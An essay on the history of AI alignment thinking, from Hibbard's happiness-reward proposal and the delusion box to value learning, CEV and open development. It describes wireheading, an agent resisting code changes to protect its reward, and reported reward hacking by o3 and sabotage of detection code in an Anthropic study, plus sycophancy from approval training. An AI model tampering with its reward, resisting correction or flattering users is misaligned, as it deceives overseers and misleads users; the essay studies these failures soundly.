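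*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that the surroundings matter just as much for an AGI. The agent's behaviour will emerge from its perceptions, reasoning and motives as they interact with a complex environment, so designers cannot foresee all of it. If a language-model agent guarded the road and its instructions falsely described the truck and the fruit seller as part of a simulation, its training, written principles and classifier might all allow the shot. The Claude models that broke into real systems during their cybersecurity tests had received a similarly false description.

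## Human approval as a reward, and agents that cheat their own goals

Bill Hibbard wanted machines to learn good behaviour by being rewarded for people's happiness. His plan needed no code of ethics or special architecture for moral thought. Companies now train language models on human approval in a similar way, so the old objections to his plan apply to systems people use every day.

### Machines that love people

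Hibbard published the idea in 2001, in an article called "Super-intelligent Machines", and developed it a year later. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard argued that laws for robots, such as Asimov's, always contain ambiguities that only an intelligent judge can settle. If the machines are the judges, the laws protect nobody. If people are the judges, the complexity of the cases will swamp them. He proposed to shape what the machine wants instead:

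1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. They build the result into a much more intelligent machine as its innate emotions.
3. The machine learns to repeat behaviour that makes people happy and to avoid behaviour that makes them unhappy.
4. It also learns to predict happiness, so that it can give up a quick success for a better result later.

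One problem Hibbard foresaw was that a machine rewarded for average happiness could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He therefore wanted it to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and to work hardest where the need was greatest. It would have no interests of its own except those it acquired to serve people better, such as making more accurate predictions. Hibbard thought these interests would be safe because they were subordinate to human ones, but Omohundro argued in his work on the basic AI drives that interests of just this kind are dangerous.

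### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He compared it with a much-repeated story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with a built-in liking for smiles would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

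Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this by email in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person, and that no tiny picture would fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), his summary of the dispute, he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

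Yudkowsky first replied that the machine does not inspect its own code and return it to the programmers if it seems foolish. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can teach it that such faces don't count. Once it can make them, its makers' frowns weigh very little against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

Yudkowsky's second reply separated two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A machine can tell two things apart using only information about those things, but it needs further information from elsewhere to sort them into "good" and "bad" as people would. Yudkowsky imagined training a machine on three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. After the machine has grown, it encounters smiley faces for the first time. The training examples fit the rule "human smiles are good" and the rule "anything smile-shaped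 is good" equally well. More computing power does not help the machine choose, because the examples contain no information about which rule the trainers had in mind.

A machine could distinguish smiley faces from people and still make smiley faces because they satisfy its goal. This is not a contradiction, since a forger can tell false banknotes from real ones better than most people and still prefer to print the false ones.

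Hibbard made a better argument in his last message. People mostly agree on what counts as a human being, and they learn this from each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine, if rewarded for agreeing with people about a category, will learn to classify as they do. This works as long as people can still correct the machine when it encounters something new. Yudkowsky feared that the new cases would come after the machine was powerful enough to ignore corrections, and Hibbard's argument gives no reason to expect them earlier.

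### How Hibbard's view changed

Hibbard rejected the hard-wired part of the plan in his second message of June 2006. He had already proposed a replacement in 2004, in which two learning processes run side by side. One keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded by happiness as the first process currently defines it.

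He asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the design, which would meet these conditions:

- The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any person does, and keeps relearning this as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.
- It combines people's happiness, for example by averaging, so that it gains nothing merely by creating more of them.
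- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect each other.

Yudkowsky dismissed this as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Most of the conditions improve how the machine adds up happiness, but his objection was to how it measures happiness. The two-process design was open to the same objection, because a machine designed to seek people's agreement could build tiny loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

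The disagreement continued after the emails. Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal in *Magical Categories*, and his AGI-11 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, lists the 2001 article among its references.

By then Hibbard had also begun to change his mind about rewards. In April 2012 he accepted that agents that learn from rewards have real problems when the reward is a signal from outside the agent, but he thought other kinds of utility function could avoid them. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he still maintained that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it would be able to, but answered that "capability does not imply motivation", the same objection Yudkowsky had illustrated with smiley faces.

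Others at the conferences also distrusted rewards. At AGI-08, Scott Livingston, Jamie Garvey and Itamar Arel (then publishing as Itamar Elhanany) discussed the moral and practical problems that a general AI built on reinforcement learning would raise. Arel's warning was stronger by AGI-11, where the schedule lists his talk as "Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence". In a book chapter the following year, he argued that an AGI founded on reinforcement learning would inevitably come into conflict with people. He also guessed that AGI might come from combining reinforcement learning with deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which are the two main ingredients of today's leading systems.

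### An agent in two equations

Several papers at AGI-11 and AGI-12 replaced these arguments with mathematics. They all started from AIXI, an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined. At each step the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o*. Its history *h* is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. In Hibbard's version, the agent calculates the value of a history and the value of an action like this:

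V(*h*) = u(*h*) + γ × (the highest V(*ha*) of any action *a*)

V(*ha*) = Σ P(*o* | *ha*) × V(*hao*)

Here u(*h*) is the utility of the history, a number between 0 and 1, and γ makes later utility count for less. The letters *ha* stand for the history followed by the action, and *hao* adds the observation that comes next. The second equation gives the action's expected utility, summed over the observations that might follow. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards.

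AIXI gets its probabilities by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far and giving more weight to the shorter ones. A program of *n* bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13. No real computer can do this in full, so the results describe what a perfect reasoner would do with a given goal. Any bad behaviour in them therefore comes from the goal rather than from poor reasoning.

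A reinforcement learner is the special case in which each observation includes a reward and u(*h*) is the latest reward. Researchers are still extending the formula to other goals. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) allow a wider class of utility functions, so they must decide how an agent should treat a hypothesis that predicts its history only up to a certain point. Some researchers interpret such a hypothesis as a chance of death.

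### The delusion box

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner put an electrode into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat switch on the current by pressing a lever. The rat pressed it without rest and lost interest in food, water and sleep. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau asked which artificial agents would do something similar.

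They put a **delusion box** between the agent and the world. As part of each action, the agent can send the box a small program that rewrites its observations before they arrive. At first the box changes nothing. Ring and Orseau then compared four agents that follow the same equations and differ only in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it observes | Sets its reward permanently to the maximum |
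| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out as many theories of the world as possible | Does not use it consistently, because the box hides the world |

The agents may use the box even when they are not certain it exists. If a reinforcement learner expects an average reward of *r* from honest behaviour, it starts using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *r*). With *r* at 0.7, that is about 77 per cent. The goal seeker may need far less confidence, because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If honest work takes ten steps and three faked observations would look like success, a confidence of 2³⁻¹⁰, or just under 1 per cent, is enough.

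Suppose a robot cleans a care home for 100 steps, and its reward depends on how content the residents' faces look to a camera. Cleaning earns 0.7 a step, or 70 in total. The robot could instead spend 5 steps sticking a photograph of a smiling face over the lens. It would earn nothing during those steps and 1.0 in each of the other 95, for a total of 95. A robot that maximizes its total reward would therefore use the photograph.

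If the robot plans 16 steps ahead, honest work still scores higher than tampering, by 11.2 to 11. From 17 steps onwards tampering scores higher, so a robot that plans further ahead has more reason to cheat. Honest work becomes the better choice again if a guard has more than a 26 per cent chance of catching the robot and switching it off before it collects anything, but the robot then also has a reason to stop the guard from interfering.

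### What a deluded agent still wants

Ring and Orseau give a reason to doubt that a wireheaded machine would be useless but harmless, like the rat. Their reinforcement learner can still reason and receive information about the world. The only remaining threat to it is that something will change its code and end the supply of reward.

To study this, they let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In the simplest case, the program either stays the same or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and earns no reward. A reinforcement learner that fully understands its situation then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. They suggest that the goal seeker could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to reach a safe state in which to use the box, so the robot in the care home might lock the door first.

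Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The equivalence holds for a special case and for an agent that already knows how its world works. They expected learning agents to end up behaving in much the same way, but did not prove it.

They concluded that a knowledge seeker might be the best basis for AGI, since it is the only agent with no lasting use for the box. It would stay in touch with reality, but it could still harm the residents because it would value them only as a source of information. It might, for example, cut off the heating to see what they do.

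A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), covers agents that can change their own code while the environment can only read it. It introduces the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent an extremely high reward if it makes itself unable to do anything but a default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that a utility-maximising agent accepts because no other action yields as much reward. If it is mistaken about the offer, it is stuck with a poor result. In the care home, a simpleton that receives 1.0 for all 100 steps collects 100. The robot should therefore accept if it is more than 70 per cent sure the offer is real, but if it is wrong, it will never clean a room again. The two papers together won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

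Yampolskiy reports in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that Orseau and Ring found that goal seekers and knowledge seekers would change their code under such pressure, while an agent that values only its original code would not. This seems to conflict with Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt (2016) gives two conditions for self-modification to be harmless. The agent must foresee how the change will affect its later behaviour, and it must judge the resulting future by its current utility function. An agent that meets both conditions keeps its goal, as Omohundro predicted, but if that goal is a high reward reading, the cleaning robot will still cover the lens.

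Yampolskiy's survey also describes a real case, in which Lenat's program Eurisko changed its own rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries. It then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat's remedy was to seal off part of the code. Yampolskiy thought this would probably work for early systems but fail for a superintelligence, which could break the protection or persuade somebody else to remove it. He found similar gaps in the other remedies he examined and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving machines.

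### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey's AGI-11 paper, "Learning What to Value", starts from the observation that a reinforcement learner's goal is always to maximise reward, whatever its designers hoped the reward would stand for. In **value learning**, the agent is uncertain which utility function is the right one and treats its experience as evidence. It chooses the action with the highest value of

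Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σ P(U | *h*) × U(*h*) ].

The outer sum is over the histories that might follow the action. The inner sum is over the candidate utility functions U, each weighted by its probability given that history.

Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the residents want clean rooms and a 20 per cent chance that they want to be left in peace. Cleaning scores 0.7 if they want clean rooms and 0 if they want peace. Doing nothing scores 0 if they want clean rooms and 1 if they want peace. The expected score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for cleaning and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for doing nothing, so the robot cleans. The photograph no longer helps, as long as the robot doesn't treat a picture it put there itself as evidence about the residents.

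The formula leaves that proviso to the designers, who have to supply P(U | *h*), the rule for what counts as evidence of what people want. A bad rule lets the robot cheat again. If the robot can talk a resident into saying "leave me in peace", and the rule treats that statement as conclusive, the probability that the residents want peace rises to 100 per cent. The robot has then learned the values that are easiest to satisfy, because doing nothing is worth 1.0, far more than 0.56.

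Armstrong (2015) analyses this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*. He points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while learning new ones, and these affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He reports a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions. In the care home, it would be sensible to require that the robot cannot expect its own actions to shift the probabilities in a chosen direction. An honest question meets this requirement, because the robot expects to hear "peace" only 20 per cent of the time, but planned persuasion does not.

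### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to change what the utility function measures. A **model-based utility function** scores the state of the world as the agent's learned model describes it, and the agent's observations matter only as evidence about that state. In Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, presented at AGI-12, the utility of a history is

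u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*) × u₀(*h*, *z*),

where *z* is a possible sequence of states inside the model and u₀ says how good it is.

In the care home, u₀ would be the residents' actual contentment according to the model. The model includes the photograph, so the robot can predict that covering the lens will leave the residents in dirty rooms. If their contentment then falls to 0.2 a step, tampering yields 95 × 0.2 = 19, far less than the 70 from honest work.

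The robot also has a reason to keep its camera clear. If a resident needs either a blanket or a drink, a robot that can see brings the right one every time, while a blind one is right only half the time. But Hibbard noted that in a completely predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would not need to keep looking.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compared an agent that has a model-based utility function with himself. He did not take methamphetamine because his model of the world told him that it would destroy his concern for his health and his wife. He conceded that the method requires an accurate model, but thought an agent without one would have much simpler problems, like those of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair.

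The example is too reassuring, because a model can predict well and still represent the wrong thing, as in the problem of smiles and smiley faces. As long as the robot works honestly, "the residents are content" and "the camera shows contented faces" are true at the same moments, so its experience fits both descriptions equally well. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model and gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 4⁻ⁿ. If the camera description is one bit shorter, it is four times as probable, and the robot goes back to the photograph.

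#### An agent that watches and an agent that acts

Hibbard thought machines could learn human values statistically, and did not expect anyone to write u₀ by hand. He drew an analogy to translation, where programs that learned from large amounts of real text worked better than programs that followed the rules linguists had spent generations writing down. But learning human values would take a powerful AI, which would be unsafe until it had learned them.

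Hibbard therefore split the job between two agents, the first of which only observes. Many safe AIs of human-level ability talk to people and act in the world on its behalf, and it uses the resulting record to work out the most probable model of the world, including everyone in it. He proved that this agent would report the model accurately and do nothing else. The proof is short because the record is complete before the agent starts calculating, and nothing it reports can change the past. He also proved that the calculation always ends, but his method searches every program up to a certain length, and there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of up to 1,000 bits.

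The other agent acts and uses the model to compute its utility function. For each possible future, it asks the modelled version of each person to rate that future between 0 and 1. It puts each rating through a curve that favours the worst off, then averages the results. If the curve is the square root, raising a person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.13 to their score before averaging, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.05.

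Hibbard noticed that an agent rewarded for human approval could cheat by changing the people who give it. His remedy was to have people rate the future as they are now, before the agent can alter them. Suppose a robot could spend 5 steps putting a drug in people's tea that would leave them blissful and helpless, and that today they would rate such a life at 0.1 per step. Under Hibbard's remedy, the robot would have to use that rating instead of the one they would give after being drugged.

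| Plan | Score from the camera | Score from the residents' later ratings | Score from the residents' present ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the rooms | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Cover the lens | 95 | 19 | 19 |
| Drug the residents | 95 | 95 | 9.5 |

Honest work is the best of the three plans only under the present ratings. Hibbard also fixed the list of people whose ratings count, so that the agent would gain nothing by creating new people who were easy to please. He later called the drugging problem "corrupting the reward generator" in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015).

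Fixed ratings go out of date, however, because people change their minds and children are born who are not on the list. Hibbard thought the agent should update its utility function periodically, but admitted that this carried its own risks. If the robot knows that an update is due, it again has a reason to drug the residents the day before, unless it judges the plan entirely by its current ratings.

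He offered no proof that the acting agent would avoid all unintended behaviour, but he claimed that it would never cause human extinction, because every sane person rates extinction close to the minimum. His formula doesn't support this, because the minimum is 0 and the agent maximises an average. If the present course is worth 0.7 and a risky plan offers a 99 per cent chance of 0.8 and a 1 per cent chance of extinction, the plan is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, so the agent chooses it.

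Hibbard's other paper at the conference, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposes a way to look for such results in advance. Designers would run a planned AI inside a simulated world and explore the future it creates, much as scientists explore a weather simulation. The designers of the care-home robot might see the drugged tea before they built anything. To stop the simulated AI from bribing them, the designers would give it a utility function that places no value on anything after the simulation ends, and nobody would look at the results until then. Hibbard thought the people using the system were the greatest risk, since they might be tempted to let the AI act in the real world for their own benefit.

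#### The Institute's prize

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won the Singularity Institute's "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper", for which the announcement of the Oxford meeting on AGI risks had offered $1,000. The prize has no connection with the Turing Award, the best-known honour in computing. The institute named the winner in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), and Hobson (2012) reported the award for Hibbard's university in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*.

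The Institute thus honoured Hibbard, whose earlier work it had used as a warning. He was no longer quite an outsider, since *Three new papers on AI risk* lists the winning paper among that year's publications by the Institute's research associates. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, described the paper as "largely forgotten", but took some comfort from its similarity to the proposals in *Human Compatible*, a widely read book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

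### Learning from more mature agents

Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov brought a related plan to the Oxford meeting and published it in 2014 as *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*. They agreed that an AGI could find undesirable ways to maximise any reward function its designers wrote in advance. In their extension of AIXI, states of the world are valuable in themselves, and rewards serve only to start the learning. The AGI is an "infant" among "mature" agents, which may be people or older AIs. It works out what the mature agents value and adopts those values. Potapov and Rodionov showed that the approach was feasible in a very simple simulated environment.

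The plan's view of moral education is the same as in Goertzel and Bugaj's, except that the infant does not need praise to learn. If the cleaning robot sees nurses close the curtains whenever a resident falls asleep, it can infer that they value the resident's rest, and close the curtains even when no nurse is there to reward it.

Behaviour alone does not reveal values. A nurse who forgets a resident's medicine may be careless, overworked or indifferent, but an infant AI that assumes people always do what they want will conclude that the medicine does not matter. It needs to know how people make mistakes before it can learn what they value. Somebody also has to decide which agents are mature. And if AIs learn from older AIs, errors can build up. If each generation copied 95 per cent of its teacher's values correctly, and new errors never cancelled old ones, about 60 per cent of the original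 values would remain after ten generations.

### Reward hacking and flattery in 2025 and 2026

To train a language model on human approval, a company first asks people to compare pairs of answers. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The company then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Hibbard proposed something very close to this in 2001, when he suggested teaching a simple machine to recognise approval and then using it to reward a more capable one. Developers usually collect new comparisons as their models change, which is closer to his 2004 version.

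A slight bias in the comparisons is enough to teach flattery. In the standard method, if people choose one kind of answer with probability *p*, its score exceeds the other's by ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time, the flattering answer scores ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2 points, higher. That advantage applies in every conversation, even with people who would have chosen the plainer answer.

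OpenAI saw the effect on a large scale in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

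Cheng and colleagues measured the problem more broadly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the model more.

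These results support Yudkowsky's side of the dispute with Hibbard. People's approval is a sign that an answer has helped them, but training on approval produced answers that won more of it without helping. The failure was far less dramatic than a galaxy of smiley faces, and it happened even though the approval came from real people rather than from pictures a machine had mistaken for them. Hibbard had asked for long-term happiness, which a thumbs-up does not measure, but long-term happiness is much harder to observe, and companies train on the data they can collect.

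The evidence on **reward hacking**, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, bears more on the delusion box. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, about 30 per cent. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7 per cent. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the code that calculated its score in the research tasks. When a task was to make a program run faster, for example, o3 sometimes tampered with the timer. As in Ring and Orseau's argument, cheating was common where the model had the means to cheat.

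METR also asked o3 whether one such trick was what the user had wanted, and it answered no all ten times. Hibbard was therefore right that a capable machine would learn to classify actions much as people do, but this would not be enough to make it act accordingly, as Muehlhauser correctly argued.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they told the model during training that the tricks were acceptable, it still cheated but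 mostly did not misbehave in other ways. Arel had predicted that rewards would turn a machine against people, and this experiment shows one way that could begin. It also shows that the outcome depends on details of training, which is evidence against his claim that it was "inevitable".

None of this confirms the strongest claim in the AGI-11 papers, that a reinforcement learner will take control of its reward and then act only to protect it. Ring and Orseau's agent chooses its actions by calculating future reward, but a language model has usually stopped receiving rewards by the time people use it. Training has strengthened whatever behaviour was rewarded before, which may be honest work, flattery or a trick with a timer, depending on what the model happened to try. Anthropic explains the unwanted actions of Mythos 5.1 as attempts to finish the user's task, which fits this weaker picture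 because it shows no sign of a plan to capture the reward. A model that could predict its own training, and cared about the reward it would receive, would be much closer to the agent with the delusion box.

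## Whose values to build in, and whether to build in the open

Hibbard's acting agent averages everyone's ratings of a possible future. Others in these debates thought that combining people's values needed far more care, because people want incompatible things and often want things they would reject if they knew more. They also disagreed about who should build the machine that would act on the combined values, and how fast.

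### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but there is a sense in which he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. **Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV)** applies the idea to the whole of humanity. A Friendly AI would work out what people would wish for if they:

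- knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes;
- thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they want;
- were more the people they wished they were, without the impulses they disown;
- had grown up further together, influencing each other as people do in real life.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010) presents an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into an AI. The designers would instead build a system to discover which goals people would want on reflection, and the AI would act only where those goals agree.

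In Yudkowsky's sense of agreement, unlike in a majority vote, a wish counts for more if a person holds it strongly, and for less if it is self-contradictory or hard to predict. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

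### Bob and the Martians

Goertzel and Pitt compared CEV with Goertzel's own proposals by imagining Bob Jones, who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Under CEV, the AI ignores this desire because Bob would not have it if he were more like the person he wishes to be.

Goertzel distrusted this kind of reasoning. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he adapted Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who wants to murder Steve, so that Fred instead wants to marry Susie. Fred hopes to outgrow lust, so an AI that extrapolates this hope concludes that he does not really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted. He added that Fred might develop into many different future Freds, and that the present Fred might not regard any of them as himself.

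In his alternative, **Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV)**, the machine starts from the goals and beliefs people actually have and looks for a single set that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence, and similar on average to the sets people hold. CAV leaves out Bob's desire because few people share it and it fits badly with the rest of what people value, not because he hopes to become peaceful.

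The Martians would be less secure if many people hated them. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want to kill them. A set of values that includes killing them then scores 0.6 for similarity, and a peaceful set scores 0.4. Nearly everyone also believes that killing is wrong, so the violent set scores 0 for consistency and the peaceful set scores 1. If the two criteria count equally, the peaceful set wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If similarity has 90 per cent of the weight, the violent set wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

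Goertzel called such weights "free parameters" and considered them an advantage, because different groups could argue for different settings. He suspected that CEV would have just as many if anybody wrote it out precisely. One reader of *Coherent Aggregated Volition* pointed out that a minority's strong desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one. CEV considers how strong a wish is, but Goertzel's four criteria do not include this.

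Goertzel and Pitt later renamed the idea **Coherent Blended Volition (CBV)** because people had mistaken it for a simple average. A blend combines the essential parts of different views into something new, and the holders of those views must agree that it keeps enough of their own. For example, Bob might accept a treaty that addresses his fears about Martians, as long as killing them is not essential to his outlook.

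| Method | Why Bob's desire drops out | How a desire like his could survive |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Bob wishes he did not have it | Many people would still have it after reflection |
| CAV | Few people share it, and it clashes with common values | Many people share it, and similarity has most of the weight |
| CBV | Bob and others agree on a view without it | Everyone who takes part in the discussion hates Martians |

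The Martians are much safer under all three methods if their wishes count. Yudkowsky wrote of the volition of humankind, which would exclude the Martians.

### If people's wishes do not converge

Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to believe that humanity's wishes would converge, or that the result would reflect recognisable human needs if they did. Even equally intelligent people can have very different ethics, because they have had different experiences in a different order.

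Yudkowsky had allowed for the possibility that human volition would be too chaotic to extrapolate. In that case, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". This answers the worry that the machine would guess, but it leaves people without the guidance they built it for. They might still get some protection, since CEV requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to cause one, and people who disagree about almost everything else may agree that they do not want to become extinct.

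CAV has no such stopping rule. The search returns the best compromise it can find, even if two halves of the population want opposite things and the compromise suits neither. But Goertzel's experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system gave him a reason to prefer a direct search to gradual extrapolation. When he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by changing one belief at a time, the process sometimes ended very far from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close by. He acknowledged that this was not quite the same as CEV.

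### A machine's synthesis or a human one

According to Goertzel and Pitt, Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) differs from Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) mainly in who works out humanity's values. Yudkowsky would leave this to a specialised program, while they preferred people working together over the internet. They thought the program's designers would have to make many subtle judgements that nobody could justify rigorously, and that software for serious discussion would be much easier to build. Goertzel also believed that outgrowing one's illusions is part of being human, so an AI that skipped to the result would take something away from people. He admitted that his approach would probably preserve more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

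Goertzel and Pitt modelled these discussions on a method that Adam Kahane and Peter Senge describe in *Solving Tough Problems*, in which opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. People had used it to help bring apartheid to a peaceful end in South Africa. Goertzel and Pitt wanted something similar on a global scale, but recognised that the internet of 2012 encouraged short messages and contact with like-minded people. They suggested that an AGI could moderate the discussions. This would bring back some of the difficulty they hoped to avoid, because a moderator who summarises millions of opinions has to judge which parts of each are essential.

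Discussion lets people object to the result before anyone acts on it, but it leaves out those who lack the time or freedom to take part and those not yet born. AI companies have not used either method on a global scale, and they write documents such as Claude's constitution themselves.

### The case for open development

Hibbard, in *Open Source AI*, his paper for the Memphis workshop, was less concerned with a machine turning against humanity than with a small group using one to rule everybody else. His argument for publishing the design runs as follows:

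1. A few experts, with money from powerful governments and companies, will build superhuman AI.
2. The results will affect everyone, so these people act as humanity's agents, whether they like it or not.
3. Agents are tempted to serve themselves, and here the temptation will be intense.
4. People can prevent such corruption only if they can see what their agents are doing.
5. The law should therefore recognise the builders' responsibility and require transparency, including an open-source design.

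Hibbard also expected outsiders to find errors, even in a supposed proof of safety. He cited his own experience with open-source software for 3D data visualization, whose users had been generous and helpful. He called this evidence anecdotal. It is also weak because few people have any motive to misuse such software.

Hibbard answered the objection that malicious people could use the code by arguing that well-meaning people would build better AIs, which would stop the bad ones. He did not think the secrecy around nuclear weapons was a good precedent. An elite has reason to hold back from using nuclear weapons because it would destroy productive capacity and lose legitimacy, but it can use AI selfishly and become more powerful without losing any productive capacity.

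Goertzel and Pitt favoured openness more cautiously. They distrusted self-appointed elites and noted that a secret project can lose control of its work if outsiders seize it, its leaders become corrupt or a member defects. They observed that terrorists make little use of dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because few have the skill to turn it into working technology. They admitted that nobody could measure how much protection this lack of skill gives. A capable AI could reduce that protection by supplying the skill.

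By 2012 the Singularity Institute preferred closed development, according to Goertzel and Pitt. The main reason for secrecy is that people who can inspect a system's code can also run it. Suppose 20 groups have the code of a nearly finished AGI, and each has a 5 per cent chance of launching it before it is safe. The chance that at least one launches it too early is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A single closed project with the same judgement has a 5 per cent chance, but outsiders cannot check its judgement. Hibbard asked how the Institute meant to enforce strict limits on AI design when Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics, and whether it planned to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react.

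OpenAI, which initially favoured openness, announced in February 2023 that this had been a mistake. The French company Mistral withheld its largest model a year later, and critics suspected that such decisions had as much to do with market position as with safety, as Chatham House recounts. As of December 2026, the best downloadable models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

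These downloadable models are usually open-weight rather than fully open-source. The developer publishes the trained model's numbers, called weights, but often not the data or the full training method. Outsiders can run the model and remove its safeguards, but they cannot easily tell from the weights what it has learned to pursue. Open weights carry most of the risk of misuse and provide only part of the transparency that Hibbard wanted. He also predicted that democratic governments would win the race with an open design, but so far private companies with closed designs are ahead. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) was still trying to build overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects.

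### Watching the builders

Another way to deal with secret projects is to watch them. Goertzel discussed "sousveillance", or mutual surveillance, in *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone* (2009), two months before his AGI-09 talk on the subject. The title comes from an Isaac Asimov story about a device that lets anyone spy on anyone. Goertzel pointed out that if such technology is coming anyway, the alternative to everyone having it may be a world in which only a chosen few can use it. Universal visibility might make people more honest with themselves and more tolerant, but it might also push them to conform. He left open whether it would be good or bad overall.

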